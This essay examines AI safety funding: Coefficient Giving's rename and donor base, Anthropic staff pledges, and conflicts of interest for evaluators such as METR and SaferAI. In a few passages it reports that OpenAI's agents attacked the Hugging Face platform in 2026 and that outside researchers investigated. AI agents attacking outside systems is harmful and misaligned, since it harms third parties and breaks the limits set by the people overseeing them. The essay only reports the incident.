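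The last reason is close to what critics had argued since 2023, that people judge an adviser partly by who pays. Open Philanthropy treated this as something a grantee should manage in order to have more influence. Critics like David Skaggs, the former congressman who wanted fellows' backers disclosed, thought the public had a right to know who was paying. Either way, grantees need more donors, and several had already concluded this. A forum post, *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities*, reported that probably more than 20 think tanks outside the US did not want to seem influenced by an American organisation.

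Many of Open Philanthropy's top grantees also wanted only a minority of their money to come from any one source, which produces a kind of automatic matching. If a think tank refuses to let Good Ventures supply more than half its budget and has raised $600,000 elsewhere, it can accept $600,000 from Good Ventures, and every extra dollar it raises lets it accept another. Open Philanthropy presented this to donors as an attraction, since their dollar would bring in a second one. The cap protects the think tank from losing all its funding at once, but Good Ventures still supplies half the budget and gives more dollars than it did before.

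Open Philanthropy also claimed that it could typically point outside donors to projects 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as the next AI safety grant Good Ventures would make. This was a pitch to donors, based on Open Philanthropy's own estimates. It is plausible mainly because Good Ventures had ruled out funding some areas, which left good projects in those areas to other donors.

Even in 2026, money from funders other than Coefficient Giving was not easy to find. In a post that spring, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a Coefficient Giving manager said the organisation had more money for AI than its staff could give away. A commenter who had sometimes evaluated grants for Tallinn's fund asked why he could then name five good organisations that could each use another $10 million. One answer was that such groups were trying to diversify their funding, and money from other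 funders was scarcer.

### Who decides

New donors add the most independence when they make their own decisions. In AI, Open Philanthropy mostly advised donors on their own giving and avoided pooled funds, in which a single team chooses grants using several donors' money. By October 2025, it was advising more than 20 individual donors on AI safety.

There is some evidence that these donors thought for themselves. In 2024 Open Philanthropy noted that they did not act on most of its recommendations, typically had other advisers, and were each interested in only a narrow part of what it proposed. That independence would be welcome to a grantee looking for a second donor. But Open Philanthropy would not have recommended a project it disliked. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, made a similar point about Anthropic's newly rich staff, arguing that they could correct funding blind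 spots only if they did not hand their decisions to Coefficient Giving.

The other advisers also have some connection to Coefficient Giving. Longview runs its own funds and gives its own advice, but Coefficient Giving has acknowledged providing it with early general operating support.

Coefficient Giving has meanwhile been making bigger grants and starting new organisations. By autumn 2026, most of the grants above $20 million that it had ever made on catastrophic risks were from that year. It committed $160 million to Resolution, a new research group led by Geoffrey Irving, and more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, which helped investigate the attack by OpenAI's agents on the software platform Hugging Face. Resolution is therefore starting out almost entirely dependent on one funder. Berger told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion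 philanthropy boom*, that infrastructure like Redwood "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". He is probably right, which is a good argument for the grants, but it also means that Redwood would be in trouble if they stopped.

Berger seems aware of the danger. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), he warned against funders who think they have all the answers and slot grantees into their plans "almost like subcontractors". Coefficient Giving defends its speed by arguing that new donors are probably coming and that organisations need time to grow before they can use the money well. On that view, more concentration now makes it easier to diversify later, but this depends on donors who have not yet given anything.

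### Where the outside money went

Donors other than Good Ventures provided about 15% of the money Open Philanthropy raised or directed in 2024 (Berger, 2025, *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*). Open Philanthropy later reported that this share came to more than $100 million. In 2025 the amount from these donors more than doubled to over $200 million, about a fifth of a total of just over $1 billion.

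In November 2024, Oliver Habryka of Lightcone offered to bet that Good Ventures supplied more than 90% of the money Open Philanthropy influenced. The 2024 figure was 85%, so he would have lost. But most of the outside money was for the Lead Exposure Action Fund, which fights lead poisoning and had raised $104 million to spend over four years. If only money that reached grantees in 2024 counted, he might have won.

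Coefficient Giving's annual reviews and announcements don't specify how much of the outside money went to AI, but the available evidence suggests it was not much. In early 2026 Coefficient Giving told Transformer that donors besides Good Ventures had recently contributed over $300 million for global health and wellbeing, a category that also includes scientific research, farm animals and economic growth. That is close to the total outside money reported for the previous two years, which was more than $100 million in 2024 and more than $200 million in 2025. All of these numbers are rounded down, so the total could still include tens of millions of dollars for AI. The Associated Press reported that the outside money went "mostly" to global health.

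In the 2024 review, Berger wrote that, apart from pooled funds and the like, Open Philanthropy had given dozens of donors recommendations for grants worth tens of millions of dollars. These covered nearly all its causes, so AI safety can only have been part of the total. The donors it advised on AI probably gave the field more than $50 million in 2024, but they ignored most of its recommendations, so they would have given much of this anyway.

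For 2026, the Coefficient Giving manager expected about $1 billion for AI from Good Ventures alone, "plus more" from dozens of other donors. Coefficient Giving was on track to commit roughly that much to AI safety in total, so either the other donors are giving fairly little or their money is not counted in the total. The $300 million was not evidence that AI safety funding had diversified. Any diversification came mostly from funders outside Coefficient Giving, such as Longview and the OpenAI Foundation.

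Outside donors' money for global health could even have made AI safety more dependent on the couple. If an outside donor gave $10 million to reduce lead poisoning, Coefficient Giving could respond by recommending that Good Ventures move $10 million from lead to AI safety. The outside donor would in effect have paid for AI safety, but all of the AI grantees' money would have come from Good Ventures. Berger said that treating donors' money as interchangeable in this way would do them a disservice, but he admitted that Open Philanthropy had no clear principles yet for handling the risk beyond being upfront about it. There is no sign that money was shifted in this way.

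Outsiders would struggle to trace money from other donors. Open Philanthropy generally left these donors' contributions out of its public grants database, partly because it did not want to take credit for their giving. After the name change, Coefficient Giving listed its grants on a separate page for each fund, where it names only donors who agree to be named.

### The new name

Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025, after considering a name change for over a year. Its first director of communications, who arrived in the summer of 2024, wanted to know whether the old name still fitted. The leadership debated the question in February 2025, hired a naming agency and agreed to change the name only if they found one they loved.

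Coefficient Giving said it changed its name mainly because it now worked with many donors, while outsiders still thought of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures as the same thing. In mathematics, a coefficient multiplies the term next to it, and the organisation hopes to multiply what its donors give. The name also contains "co", for collaboration, and "efficient". Tuna told Stanford PACS that she and Moskovitz had always meant its research to be available to other donors, and that it could serve more of them now that the couple were approaching the rate of giving they wanted.

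Open Philanthropy also changed its name for two smaller reasons. First, people confused it with better-known organisations. Some journalists thought it was part of OpenAI, and some potential grantees thought it was George Soros's Open Society Foundations. Second, "Open" implied more transparency than the organisation now practised. When the founders chose the name in 2014, the organisation published notes from nearly every conversation it had with an expert, but it later stopped because the practice did not scale well.

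| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Programmes | Internal departments, a few of them with outside donors | Funds that any large donor can join |
| Advice to donors | Usually for people giving $1 million or more a year (March 2025) | Free, for people giving $250,000 or more a year |
| Grant records | One central database | Separate featured grants for each fund |
| Websites | Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures each had one | Both redesigned, with a statement from the couple on Good Ventures' |
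| Main donor | Good Ventures | Good Ventures, with plans to give more |
| Chair | Tuna | Tuna |
| Method | Causes that are important, neglected and tractable | Same |
| Effective altruism | A funder of the movement | Same |

Open Philanthropy lowered its threshold for advice in October 2025, a month before it changed its name. Tuna's title had recently changed from president to chair, but Berger wrote in March 2025 that her responsibilities would stay the same. The staff stayed on in the same jobs. The partnerships team, which works with outside donors, grew from 2 people to 10 during 2025.

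Pooled funds fit poorly with Open Philanthropy's argument six weeks earlier that AI grantees needed separate, identifiable donors. A donor who joins the new AI fund, Navigating Transformative AI, adds money but leaves the choice of grants to Coefficient Giving's staff. Coefficient Giving partly addressed this by offering donors individual lists of suggested grants in areas where it thought a variety of funders mattered most. Such a list would be a better choice than the fund for a donor who wants to make AI safety more independent.

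### Whether the critics caused it

None of the official explanations of the new name mentions conflicts of interest, so any link between the name and that criticism is interpretation. The explanations are Berger's essay, the communications director's account, the press release by Coefficient Giving (2025), its staff's answers on the Effective Altruism Forum, and Tuna's later interview.

The new name describes work with other donors that had begun in earnest in 2024. Open Philanthropy may also have wanted to drop a name that had appeared in two years of hostile articles. The timing fits, and being mistaken for part of OpenAI must have been especially unwelcome for a funder whose $30 million grant to OpenAI critics kept bringing up. But an organisation trying to shed its past would have been unlikely to announce the same day, on the Effective Altruism Forum, that its relationship with effective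 altruism had not changed. Berger told Smith the following year that the effective altruism label had "a lot of baggage", though he still defended the idea behind it.

Another renaming, which got much less attention, is a stronger case of a response to critics. On 15 October 2025 Open Philanthropy announced in *AI Program Update* (2025) that its "Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence" programme would become "Navigating Transformative AI". It wanted the name to reflect the full scope of the work and "address some common misconceptions", though the vast majority of the work was still about preventing catastrophes. This seems to be a reply to people who saw the programme as hostile to AI, a complaint about its agenda and not about anyone's shares.

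A critic could say that dropping "Open" from the name belatedly reflected a decline in transparency, since Open Philanthropy had stopped publishing most staff relationships in 2017. The communications director more or less conceded that the organization had become less transparent, though she was writing about interview notes and candid remarks on new hires.

### How people received it

Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum, who are mostly sympathetic, accepted the reasons but were lukewarm about the name. The first commenter found it "mathsy/nerdy/complicated" and pointed out that most people don't know what a coefficient is. In one of the more popular comments, Agnes Stenlund was wary of any name that needs a long explanation, because most people will never hear the explanation. She wanted to know whether anyone had tested the name on the intended audience. Others replied that a funder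 looking for multimillionaires doesn't need broad appeal. Someone answered that most multimillionaires aren't into "clunky nerd stuff" either.

Much of the thread, which Coefficient Giving had started, was about what to call the organisation for short, and "CoGi" had some support. One reader bought the web address coefficientgivi.ng and offered it to the organisation for free. Another complained that effective altruist groups change their names too often and lose the recognition they have built up. Nobody in the thread suggested that the change was related to conflicts of interest or would help with them.

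The press release quoted Bill Gates praising the change as a way to bring more donors into neglected areas. His foundation was already a partner in the lead fund, so he was not an independent observer.

Criticism continued after the name change. When Kevin Bass attacked METR's funding in September 2026, he named Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures together, ten months after Coefficient Giving had tried to stop people confusing the two. That same month, Smith told Berger that some people thought of his organisation as the "Anthropic Foundation". "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation," Berger said, adding that it did not have the same personal stakes as others in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI. That may well be true of his own staff. But most of the $7 billion the organisation had given away by then came from Moskovitz and Tuna, who had donated Anthropic shares, which were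 rising in value, to a nonprofit that neither they nor their spokesperson had named.

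## Money from AI company founders and employees, and who may accept it

Anthropic's founders and employees may soon give far more than Moskovitz and Tuna. In January 2026 the company's seven co-founders pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and thousands of employees own shares that they can sell or donate. AI safety groups have wanted more donors for years, and these are the most likely new ones, but many of those groups test Anthropic, rate it or lobby about it.

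### How much they have promised

In March 2026 Transformer estimated that the founders' pledge was worth $37.8 billion. It assumed that each founder owned about 1.8% of Anthropic and that the company would list at its February valuation of $380 billion. By November each founder's share was closer to 1.4%, but the company was worth about four times its February valuation. The Associated Press valued the pledge at $112 billion at the listing price, which is 80% of the founders' combined stake if all seven hold as many shares as Daniela Amodei does.

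The value of the pledge has since ranged from about $100 billion, at the shares' low on 25 November, to about $165 billion, at their record price on 3 December.

TechCrunch estimated that Anthropic's listing could send up to $156 billion to charity, according to UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*. The total covers a company fund, employees' pledges and the company's matching gifts at a share price of about $95, but excludes the founders' pledge. The table values all four at the same two share prices.

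| Promise | Shares | At the listing price, $83 | At the record price, $122.18 | Who chooses the recipients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' 80% | about 1.35 billion | $112 billion | $165 billion | Each founder |
| Employees' pledges | about 240 million | $20 billion | $30 billion | Each employee |
| Company match for those pledges | at least 550 million | $46 billion | $67 billion | Presumably the employee |
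| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | nearly 850 million | $71 billion | $104 billion | Anthropic |

Together they total about 3 billion shares, or nearly 18% of the company. Anthropic's own figure is roughly 20%, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*, so there is probably little double counting. The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns, so its grants will be company money. The board may add another 2% of Anthropic's shares each time the company's value rises by half. The first step comes at about $124.50 a share, just above the December record.

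Most of these promises cannot be enforced. Anthropic's listing documents state that the founders' pledges are not legally binding and that the founders can withdraw them, according to Takvim's *Yüzde 10 bağış sözüyle başlayan hareketin üyeleri milyarder oldu* (2026). At least 50 current and former staff have also signed a pledge, popular among effective altruists, to give away 10% of their income, which is also unenforceable. Anthropic's commitment to match employee donations is firmer. About half of its employees take part, according to The New Indian Express' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund*, and the company has set shares aside for the match, though it owes them only if the employee gives first.

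A pledge to donate equity can be made legally binding. Elizabeth Barnes, who runs METR, once worked at OpenAI and owned some of its equity. OpenAI would not let her donate it or put it in a donor-advised fund, so in September 2021 she made a legally binding pledge to give away 80% of it. Anthropic's founders also pledged 80%, but their pledge is not legally binding. They may well keep it anyway. Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher and harsh critic of effective altruism, told Transformer he expected Anthropic's staff mostly to honour their pledges.

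### How a donation could soften an evaluator

Suppose an Anthropic engineer owns $10 million of shares, gives $2 million to a nonprofit that tests Claude, and keeps the rest. If the nonprofit then finds a serious flaw, Anthropic delays a model, and the shares fall by 10%, she loses $800,000.

The donor may not mind, and may have donated because she wanted someone to find such flaws. But the nonprofit's director cannot be sure of that, and he has salaries to pay next year. He might describe the flaw a little more gently without her ever asking. Having forty such donors would not help him much if they all worked at Anthropic.

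Donors can also shape the field by choosing which groups to fund, even if every group reports its findings honestly. Most Anthropic employees believe that a careful company should build advanced AI, so they will tend to fund groups that test models rather than groups that want to stop companies from building them. Transformer expected little of the money to reach PauseAI or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), both of which want AI development halted. After ten years of such funding, the testing groups would be large and the campaign groups small. Not every donor will follow this pattern. Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic warning that AI could escape human control, signed the 10% pledge.

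This matters more because there are few outside evaluators. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a study of 75 system cards (the documents in which companies describe a new model and its tests), traced 519 evaluations to the people who ran and funded them. The companies ran 68% themselves. The same few outsiders did work for several companies, and some took money from a company whose models they helped evaluate.

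One reply is that money an employee has given away is no longer hers. This is true of money the evaluator already has and, legally, of money in a donor-advised fund, which she cannot take back. But she can still recommend that next year's grant go elsewhere, and she still owns $8 million of shares. The reply is strongest for a large gift that covers several years and arrives all at once.

Another reply is that the work would not happen without this money. For evaluators in 2026 this is doubtful, because Coefficient Giving had more money for AI than its staff could give away. An evaluator that refused donations from Anthropic's employees could probably have turned to Coefficient Giving instead, but it would then have depended more on one funder, whose main donors had put their own Anthropic shares into a nonprofit. The reply is more persuasive for groups that Coefficient Giving won't fund,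 though Anthropic's staff are unlikely to fund several of those either.

Refusing this money will also mean giving up larger sums. Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both go public, according to The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. If 5% of that went to AI safety, the field would receive $2 billion a year, more than all the funders in the 2026 bulletin combined expected to give.

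### What each group accepts

METR has the strictest rules among the evaluators. Barnes wrote in a fundraising post that METR had never accepted payment from frontier AI companies for running evaluations. METR told Transformer that it also refuses donations from the companies' executives and from "people we work directly with on major risk management decisions". As written, this rule would let METR take money from an Anthropic engineer who had nothing to do with its work. METR said that it was much stricter in practice and had turned down donations to protect its impartiality. That is reassuring, but outsiders can't check an unwritten rule, and a later director could drop it without anyone noticing.

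Epoch AI accepts company money and relies on disclosure, which it improved after the FrontierMath dispute. Its list of funders leaves out anyone who gives less than $70,000, which made sense when most of the money came from foundations. But twenty employees of one company could donate $60,000 each, and the $1.2 million would not appear on the list.

Transformer reported that three other groups, the Center for AI Safety, MIRI and the research nonprofit FAR AI, had no published policy on donations from employees of frontier AI companies. It did not report that they took such donations. The report came out eight months before Anthropic went public, and any of the three may have adopted a policy since. The Tarbell journalism fellowship already refuses donations from frontier AI companies and their employees.

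Anthropic's match makes all these rules harder to apply. The company adds three shares for every share a longer-serving employee gives, and one for every share from a newer employee. A $1 million gift from an early engineer could therefore arrive as $4 million, $3 million of it from Anthropic. A group that refuses company money but accepts employees' money would have to turn down the match or admit that it takes company money. Based on the figures in the table, the company supplies about 70% of what employees appear to give overall.

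The gifts also come as shares, so a charity's budget depends on Anthropic's share price until it sells them. An evaluator could easily accept only cash, and a donor-advised fund can sell the shares before passing on the money.

### Anthropic's rule for its own reviewers

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and promised regular reports on its models' risks, with outside review of some reports. An outside reviewer sees the report with few or no redactions and publishes a commentary on it. The review is required only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out so much that readers can't judge the risk. The first version of the rewritten policy defined a highly capable model as one that could fit two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

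Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* sets these conditions for reviewers:

- The organisation may not have a financial interest in Anthropic.
- Neither the people doing the review nor their managers, up to the top, may have one.
- None of these people may be related to, in a relationship with or living with anyone at Anthropic.
- Reviewers should have reason to be candid. A team whose income, reputation and success depend entirely on AI companies' goodwill would not qualify.

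The personal conditions are strict enough that they would have ruled out Holden Karnofsky, whose wife is Anthropic's president, even while he was at Carnegie. They would also rule out Epoch AI if its AI investments include Anthropic shares.

The list does not mention donors. An evaluator that owned no shares could get most of its budget from Anthropic's employees and still meet the conditions on financial interests. The condition about candour might exclude it, but the example given there is about companies continuing to work with a reviewer, not their staff's private donations.

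Karnofsky, who led the work on the new policy, noted in his LessWrong post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many employees were "socially integrated into the AI safety community" and could become a major source of donations to possible reviewers. But the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* online in August 2026 had the same conditions, with no limit on donors. Anthropic could ask each reviewer what percentage of its income came from people who hold Anthropic shares, and publish the answers.

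Anthropic says that since 29 April 2026 its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, has had to approve the choice of reviewers and can request a review itself. This is an improvement, because trustees could now reject an evaluator over its donors.

The question could soon matter in practice. Anthropic stated in its listing documents that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research, according to a post on Zach Stein-Perlman's page at the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research. According to another post there, METR staff spent 12 August to 29 October inside Anthropic, with unusually broad access, measuring how much AI was speeding up AI research.

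Charities are also no longer the only candidates for this kind of work. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic, and each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years, according to Anthropic's *News*. Accenture is big enough to survive losing Anthropic as a partner, while many nonprofits could not survive losing their largest donor. However, Accenture sends its engineers to be trained on Claude, so it has commercial reasons to stay on good terms with Anthropic.

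### "Who Funds the Watchdogs"

The fullest version of the complaint is *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a mid-2026 article in the newsletter Inside the Black Box. It argued that the money behind nearly every outside check on AI companies comes from a few sources close to those companies, and that the founders' pledge would make this worse. It compared AI safety with medicine, where a drug company that funds the institute evaluating its drugs must follow disclosure rules. The article found no evidence that Karnofsky had influenced Coefficient Giving's grants from his job at Anthropic, but objected that nothing would stop him from doing so.

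Some of the article's numbers are wrong. It correctly gave $336 million as Coefficient Giving's spending on AI safety since 2017, but later gave the same figure as the organization's spending on all causes since 2011. The figure comes from a LessWrong analysis, which put AI safety at about 12% of $2.8 billion in total grants, according to Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving*. The article also called the founders' $37.8 billion pledge "roughly seven times" the $336 million, when it is about 112 times as much. Good Ventures reports giving more than $5 billion to all causes, and the pledge is about seven times that, so the writer may have mixed up the two totals.

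The article put Coefficient Giving's share of AI safety funding at 30% to 40%. The funder bulletin's estimates for 2025 imply 72%, so the article probably understated its case on this point.

The article opened with Redwood Research, whose revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024. The drop looks worse than it was because charities often record a multi-year grant in the year they receive it, and Redwood spent only $2.9 million in 2024 and still had $6.5 million in assets. By September 2026, The Next Web reported, Redwood was operating on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. The revenue drop and the new grant both support the article's point that one funder's decision can determine whether Redwood succeeds or fails, but by the time most people read the article, Redwood had far more money than before.

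The claim that AI safety has no safeguards also goes too far. Coefficient Giving's staff have to declare close friends and past employers, and may have to step aside from a grant. Anthropic's conditions for reviewers are another safeguard, though incomplete. The article was more convincing when it pointed out that no law requires these safeguards. The organisations it named do not seem to have answered it publicly.

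### An evaluator funded by a shareholder

METR is the article's good example of an evaluator that moved away from the dominant funder, and its donors now include the Pew Charitable Trusts. But it also received $548,000 in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round, according to Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Model Evaluation & Threat Research (METR)*. A plain grant made up $120,000 of this, and the rest included matching money. The money came from Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first big investment round.

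METR's rule allows this because Tallinn is not an executive and doesn't work at Anthropic. Anthropic's conditions also allow it, because METR owns no shares. But a 1% fall from the listing price would cost Tallinn up to $22 million for every $1 million he invested in 2021 and still holds, which is about forty times the grant. He has far more at stake than the engineer whose gift METR might turn down.

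Tallinn's grant is probably harmless, because METR has other donors and could lose this one without closing. Tallinn also signed the 2023 call for a pause, so he is unlikely to punish an evaluator for being too hard on the industry. METR's dependence on companies for access to unreleased models is more worrying. They grant this access voluntarily, and a company that disliked METR's findings could stop.

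The same facts would look much worse if Tallinn supplied most of an evaluator's budget. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* describes one such case, SaferAI, which scores AI companies on their safety practices. Tallinn is its main funder, and an Anthropic researcher sits on its advisory board and has commented on the scoring method. SaferAI consistently ranks Anthropic first, but it has also lowered Anthropic's score, from 2.2 out of 5 to 1.9 and then to about 1.7. The article reports three downgrades but gives only these three scores, which show only two.

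The falling scores are some evidence of SaferAI's independence, since a rater trying to please Tallinn would be unlikely to cut them. The evidence isn't conclusive, because Anthropic gains more from being ranked above its competitors than from any particular score. Anthropic may deserve first place, but readers would need a comparable ranking from someone with no Anthropic money to tell. SaferAI also publishes no conflict-of-interest policy explaining how it handles its funder's stake.

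An evaluator could refuse money from everyone with a large stake in a company it tests, whatever their job. METR might manage that, given the donors it has already found, but the whole field could not. By the bulletin's estimates, the field would have about $140 million in 2026 without the funders that have had a stake in OpenAI or Anthropic and without Longview, some of whose donors may own shares in those companies.

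A cap would be more practical. If no shareholder, and no group of employees from one company, could supply more than a tenth of an evaluator's budget, the evaluator could lose any one of them and keep operating. It would have to ask donors where they work so that it could count each company's employees together, along with any shares the company gives to match their donations.

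## Whether the steps restored credibility or conceded the critics' framing

The funders and experts gave up shares, posts and donors partly so that people would believe them. One view is that this worked, and another is that it was a mistake because every remedy suggested to the public that the critics had a point.

The argument that the steps restored credibility has three premises:

1. The critics' charge was that people warning about AI would profit from the rules they wanted.
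2. The steps ended that private gain.
3. Audiences then trusted the experts more.

So does the argument that the steps conceded the critics' framing:

1. Anyone who adopts a remedy admits the charge.
2. The charge was unfair, because it judged arguments by who paid for them.
3. The admission encouraged more attacks.

Both arguments could be partly right, since a funder could win over some officials and still give its opponents something to use.

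### The charge was wider than private gain

In October 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering". Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Dario Amodei published a long rebuttal of "inaccurate claims" about the company's policies. The investor Reid Hoffman called Anthropic "one of the good guys" and said his firm, Greylock, had invested in it. Sacks then attacked Hoffman for funding legal campaigns against Trump.

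Sacks accused a company with an obvious interest in the law, so nothing Moskovitz, Karnofsky or Hendrycks gave up could have answered him. His attack is also weak evidence of whether moving the Moskovitz and Tuna shares worked, because the public didn't learn of the transfer until the following month. Nolan noted that Anthropic was the only major AI company to back SB 53, a California law that requires more transparency from leading AI companies. This support fits Sacks's theory, since a rich company can afford to comply, but it also fits Amodei's account of himself as someone who wants regulation.

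By September 2026 Sacks had left his White House post but still advised Trump. Scribner (2026) reported in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that he was now attacking a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of organisations linked to effective altruism, whose rules he thought would handicap the United States against other countries. That complaint does not depend on whether anyone in those organisations has a financial interest.

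The "Anthropic Foundation" nickname, which Smith raised with Alexander Berger that month, is about allegiance and future funding more than anyone's personal finances. Smith called Coefficient Giving a favourite of Anthropic's executives and expected it to be one of the two main channels for new money from the AI listings. Berger denied the label and said his organisation shared notes with the OpenAI Foundation, which had hired away one of his colleagues to run its work on AI and disease. That is decent evidence that Coefficient Giving hasn't taken sides against OpenAI, but it doesn't show how the organisation would behave if Anthropic's staff became major donors. Berger said he had "basically no idea" how much they would give.

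A defender of the first argument could reply that private gain made everything else look sinister. Foundations in Washington routinely pay for experts who share their views, but it is more alarming when an investor pays for experts on the regulation of his own investment. Once the private gain is gone, people can argue about the foundation's views on their merits. I think this is right, but it shows only that the steps removed one charge, not that they restored credibility.

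### Holly Elmore's accusation

Some critics inside the field have the opposite worry, that Open Philanthropy is too kind to Anthropic. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, complained in 2023 that effective altruist institutions would not fund campaigns for a pause. In *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, a later fundraising post, she wrote that Open Philanthropy had given her "nonsensical reasons" in 2023 for not exploring a pause, that the real reason was that "they serve Anthropic's interests", and that it had lied to her.

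Elmore offered no document or witness, so her claim rests on her reading of other people's motives. In the comments she also gave a milder explanation, that effective altruists dismiss a pause because they fear losing their reputation with the industry and their access to it. A funder could want access to Anthropic without caring whether Anthropic makes money.

Coefficient Giving does not seem to have answered Elmore publicly, but other people in the thread did. One thought the two sides simply disagreed about how well a pause movement would work, how much useful safety work happens inside the companies, and how likely a catastrophe is. She replied that this took many of effective altruism's assumptions for granted. Another commenter agreed that the movement had a problem with conflicts of interest but thought her tone would drive away undecided people.

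Jaan Tallinn's giving is the best evidence against Elmore's explanation. She said PauseAI US had received money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes much of his giving. Tallinn and Moskovitz both invested in Anthropic in 2021, yet only Tallinn's money seems to have reached her campaign. Owning the shares therefore can't be the whole reason for Open Philanthropy's refusal, though it could be part of it, since Moskovitz and Tallinn may have weighed the same financial interest differently.

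In March 2026, Transformer reported her accusation in an article that also disclosed Coefficient Giving as the publication's main funder, so at least one grantee felt able to publish the charge. But none of the funders' steps addressed her complaint, which was about what they refused to fund.

### Who still stood to gain

Moskovitz answered Kevin Bass's viral post in September 2026 by writing, "Our Anthropic shares are entirely in our foundation — no personal benefit", according to Protos. This is the clearest statement that the couple kept no shares. It also suggests that Good Ventures holds the shares, though he did not name it.

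That reply addressed private gain, but Bass was objecting to institutional dependence. He had written that evaluators and AI journalism groups were "financially dependent on the same exploding $7 billion money pile". Moving the shares into a foundation ended the couple's private interest but created the institutional interest Bass was complaining about. Berger replied that the shares had not literally gone to Coefficient Giving. A commenter then brought up Karnofsky's marriage to Daniela Amodei, although Karnofsky had left Coefficient Giving two years earlier.

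People who had taken other steps, or none, also continued to profit personally. Karnofsky's household still has billions of dollars in Anthropic shares, and the company's co-founders have pledged to give away most of their wealth but can change their minds.

People inside the field discuss this exposure openly. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80% of their value within two years. He suspected that "funders like Jaan [Tallinn] and Dustin [Moskovitz] are pretty leveraged into AI". One person he consulted reported that Claude's estimate of the chance of a crash was 10% and said their own would be higher, if anything. Chen worried that charities' dependence on AI-linked money could leave them without budgets, and Bass worried that it could lead them to go easy on Anthropic.

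### OpenAI brings in METR and Redwood

The best evidence that someone trusted the experts is that OpenAI let researchers from METR and Redwood Research investigate after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Critics describe both organizations as part of Coefficient Giving's network. Smith reported that Redwood received a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving in November 2025, but he did not describe METR as a grantee. Bass claimed that METR depended on Good Ventures' money, but Protos did not verify this. METR had announced $71 million in new commitments over six months, though the total doesn't show how much came from any one source.

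OpenAI had more reason than most to worry about these ties, because an evaluator that wanted Anthropic's shares to rise would have a motive to judge Anthropic's main rival harshly. OpenAI invited the researchers anyway, which suggests that it didn't take the "Anthropic's payroll" theory very seriously, or thought refusing them would look worse.

The company may also have had few alternatives. METR's chief executive, Elizabeth Barnes, said that the organisation was struggling to hire enough researchers even with plenty of money, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. If few people are qualified, a company in trouble will call on them whatever it thinks of their donors.

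The invitation also does not show that trust had been restored. METR grew out of an evaluation project that began in 2022, before the Politico story, and AI companies were already letting it test their models. There is no sign that OpenAI chose METR because Moskovitz had moved his shares or because Muehlhauser had left Anthropic's board.

The trust was also limited. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported that two METR researchers and one from another nonprofit had two days on site at first and six in total. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers".

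In November OpenAI chose METR and three other groups, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, to assess its internal models and safety measures. Mother Jones objected to the terms. Apollo was due to spend four months inside OpenAI, but OpenAI would choose which staff Apollo could interview and could withhold information. Transluce could see only the models and documents that OpenAI had approved. METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed in October. The magazine, which disclosed that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI, did not mention the assessors' donors. An evaluator with no funding conflicts would face the same problem if the company controlled what it saw.

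### Whether a remedy admits the charge

In public ethics, people can avoid an appearance of conflict without admitting guilt. US law requires federal judges to step aside from any case in which someone might reasonably question their impartiality, and doing so is not an admission of bias. Similarly, the National Academies define a conflict of interest in terms of risk, and someone can reduce a risk without having done anything wrong.

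The people taking these steps often cited appearances as a reason. Gray Swan announced that Hendrycks would give up his shares to avoid "even the appearance" of a conflict, and METR told Transformer that it had declined donations to maintain its "actual and perceived impartiality".

Lawyers see a recusal as routine because judges follow a rule that existed before the case, but most of the public doesn't see a funder's one-off step that way. When an advocate gives up shares within days of a hostile article, as Hendrycks did, people ask why he didn't do it earlier. Ian Hogarth's sale gave critics less to object to because he agreed to it when he took the job.

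Many of the steps can't have been admissions. Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021, and Horizon had planned its separation from Open Philanthropy before the press took an interest. Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving gave other reasons for the 2024 cuts and the new name. Outsiders who know only that the criticism came first might still assume it caused the steps, which is a reason to publish dates and explanations promptly.

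### Judging a claim by who paid for it

Critics can use the source of a think tank's funding as an excuse to avoid its arguments. If a think tank calculates that a licensing threshold would cover forty start-ups, anyone can check the calculation, and who paid for it doesn't affect whether it is correct.

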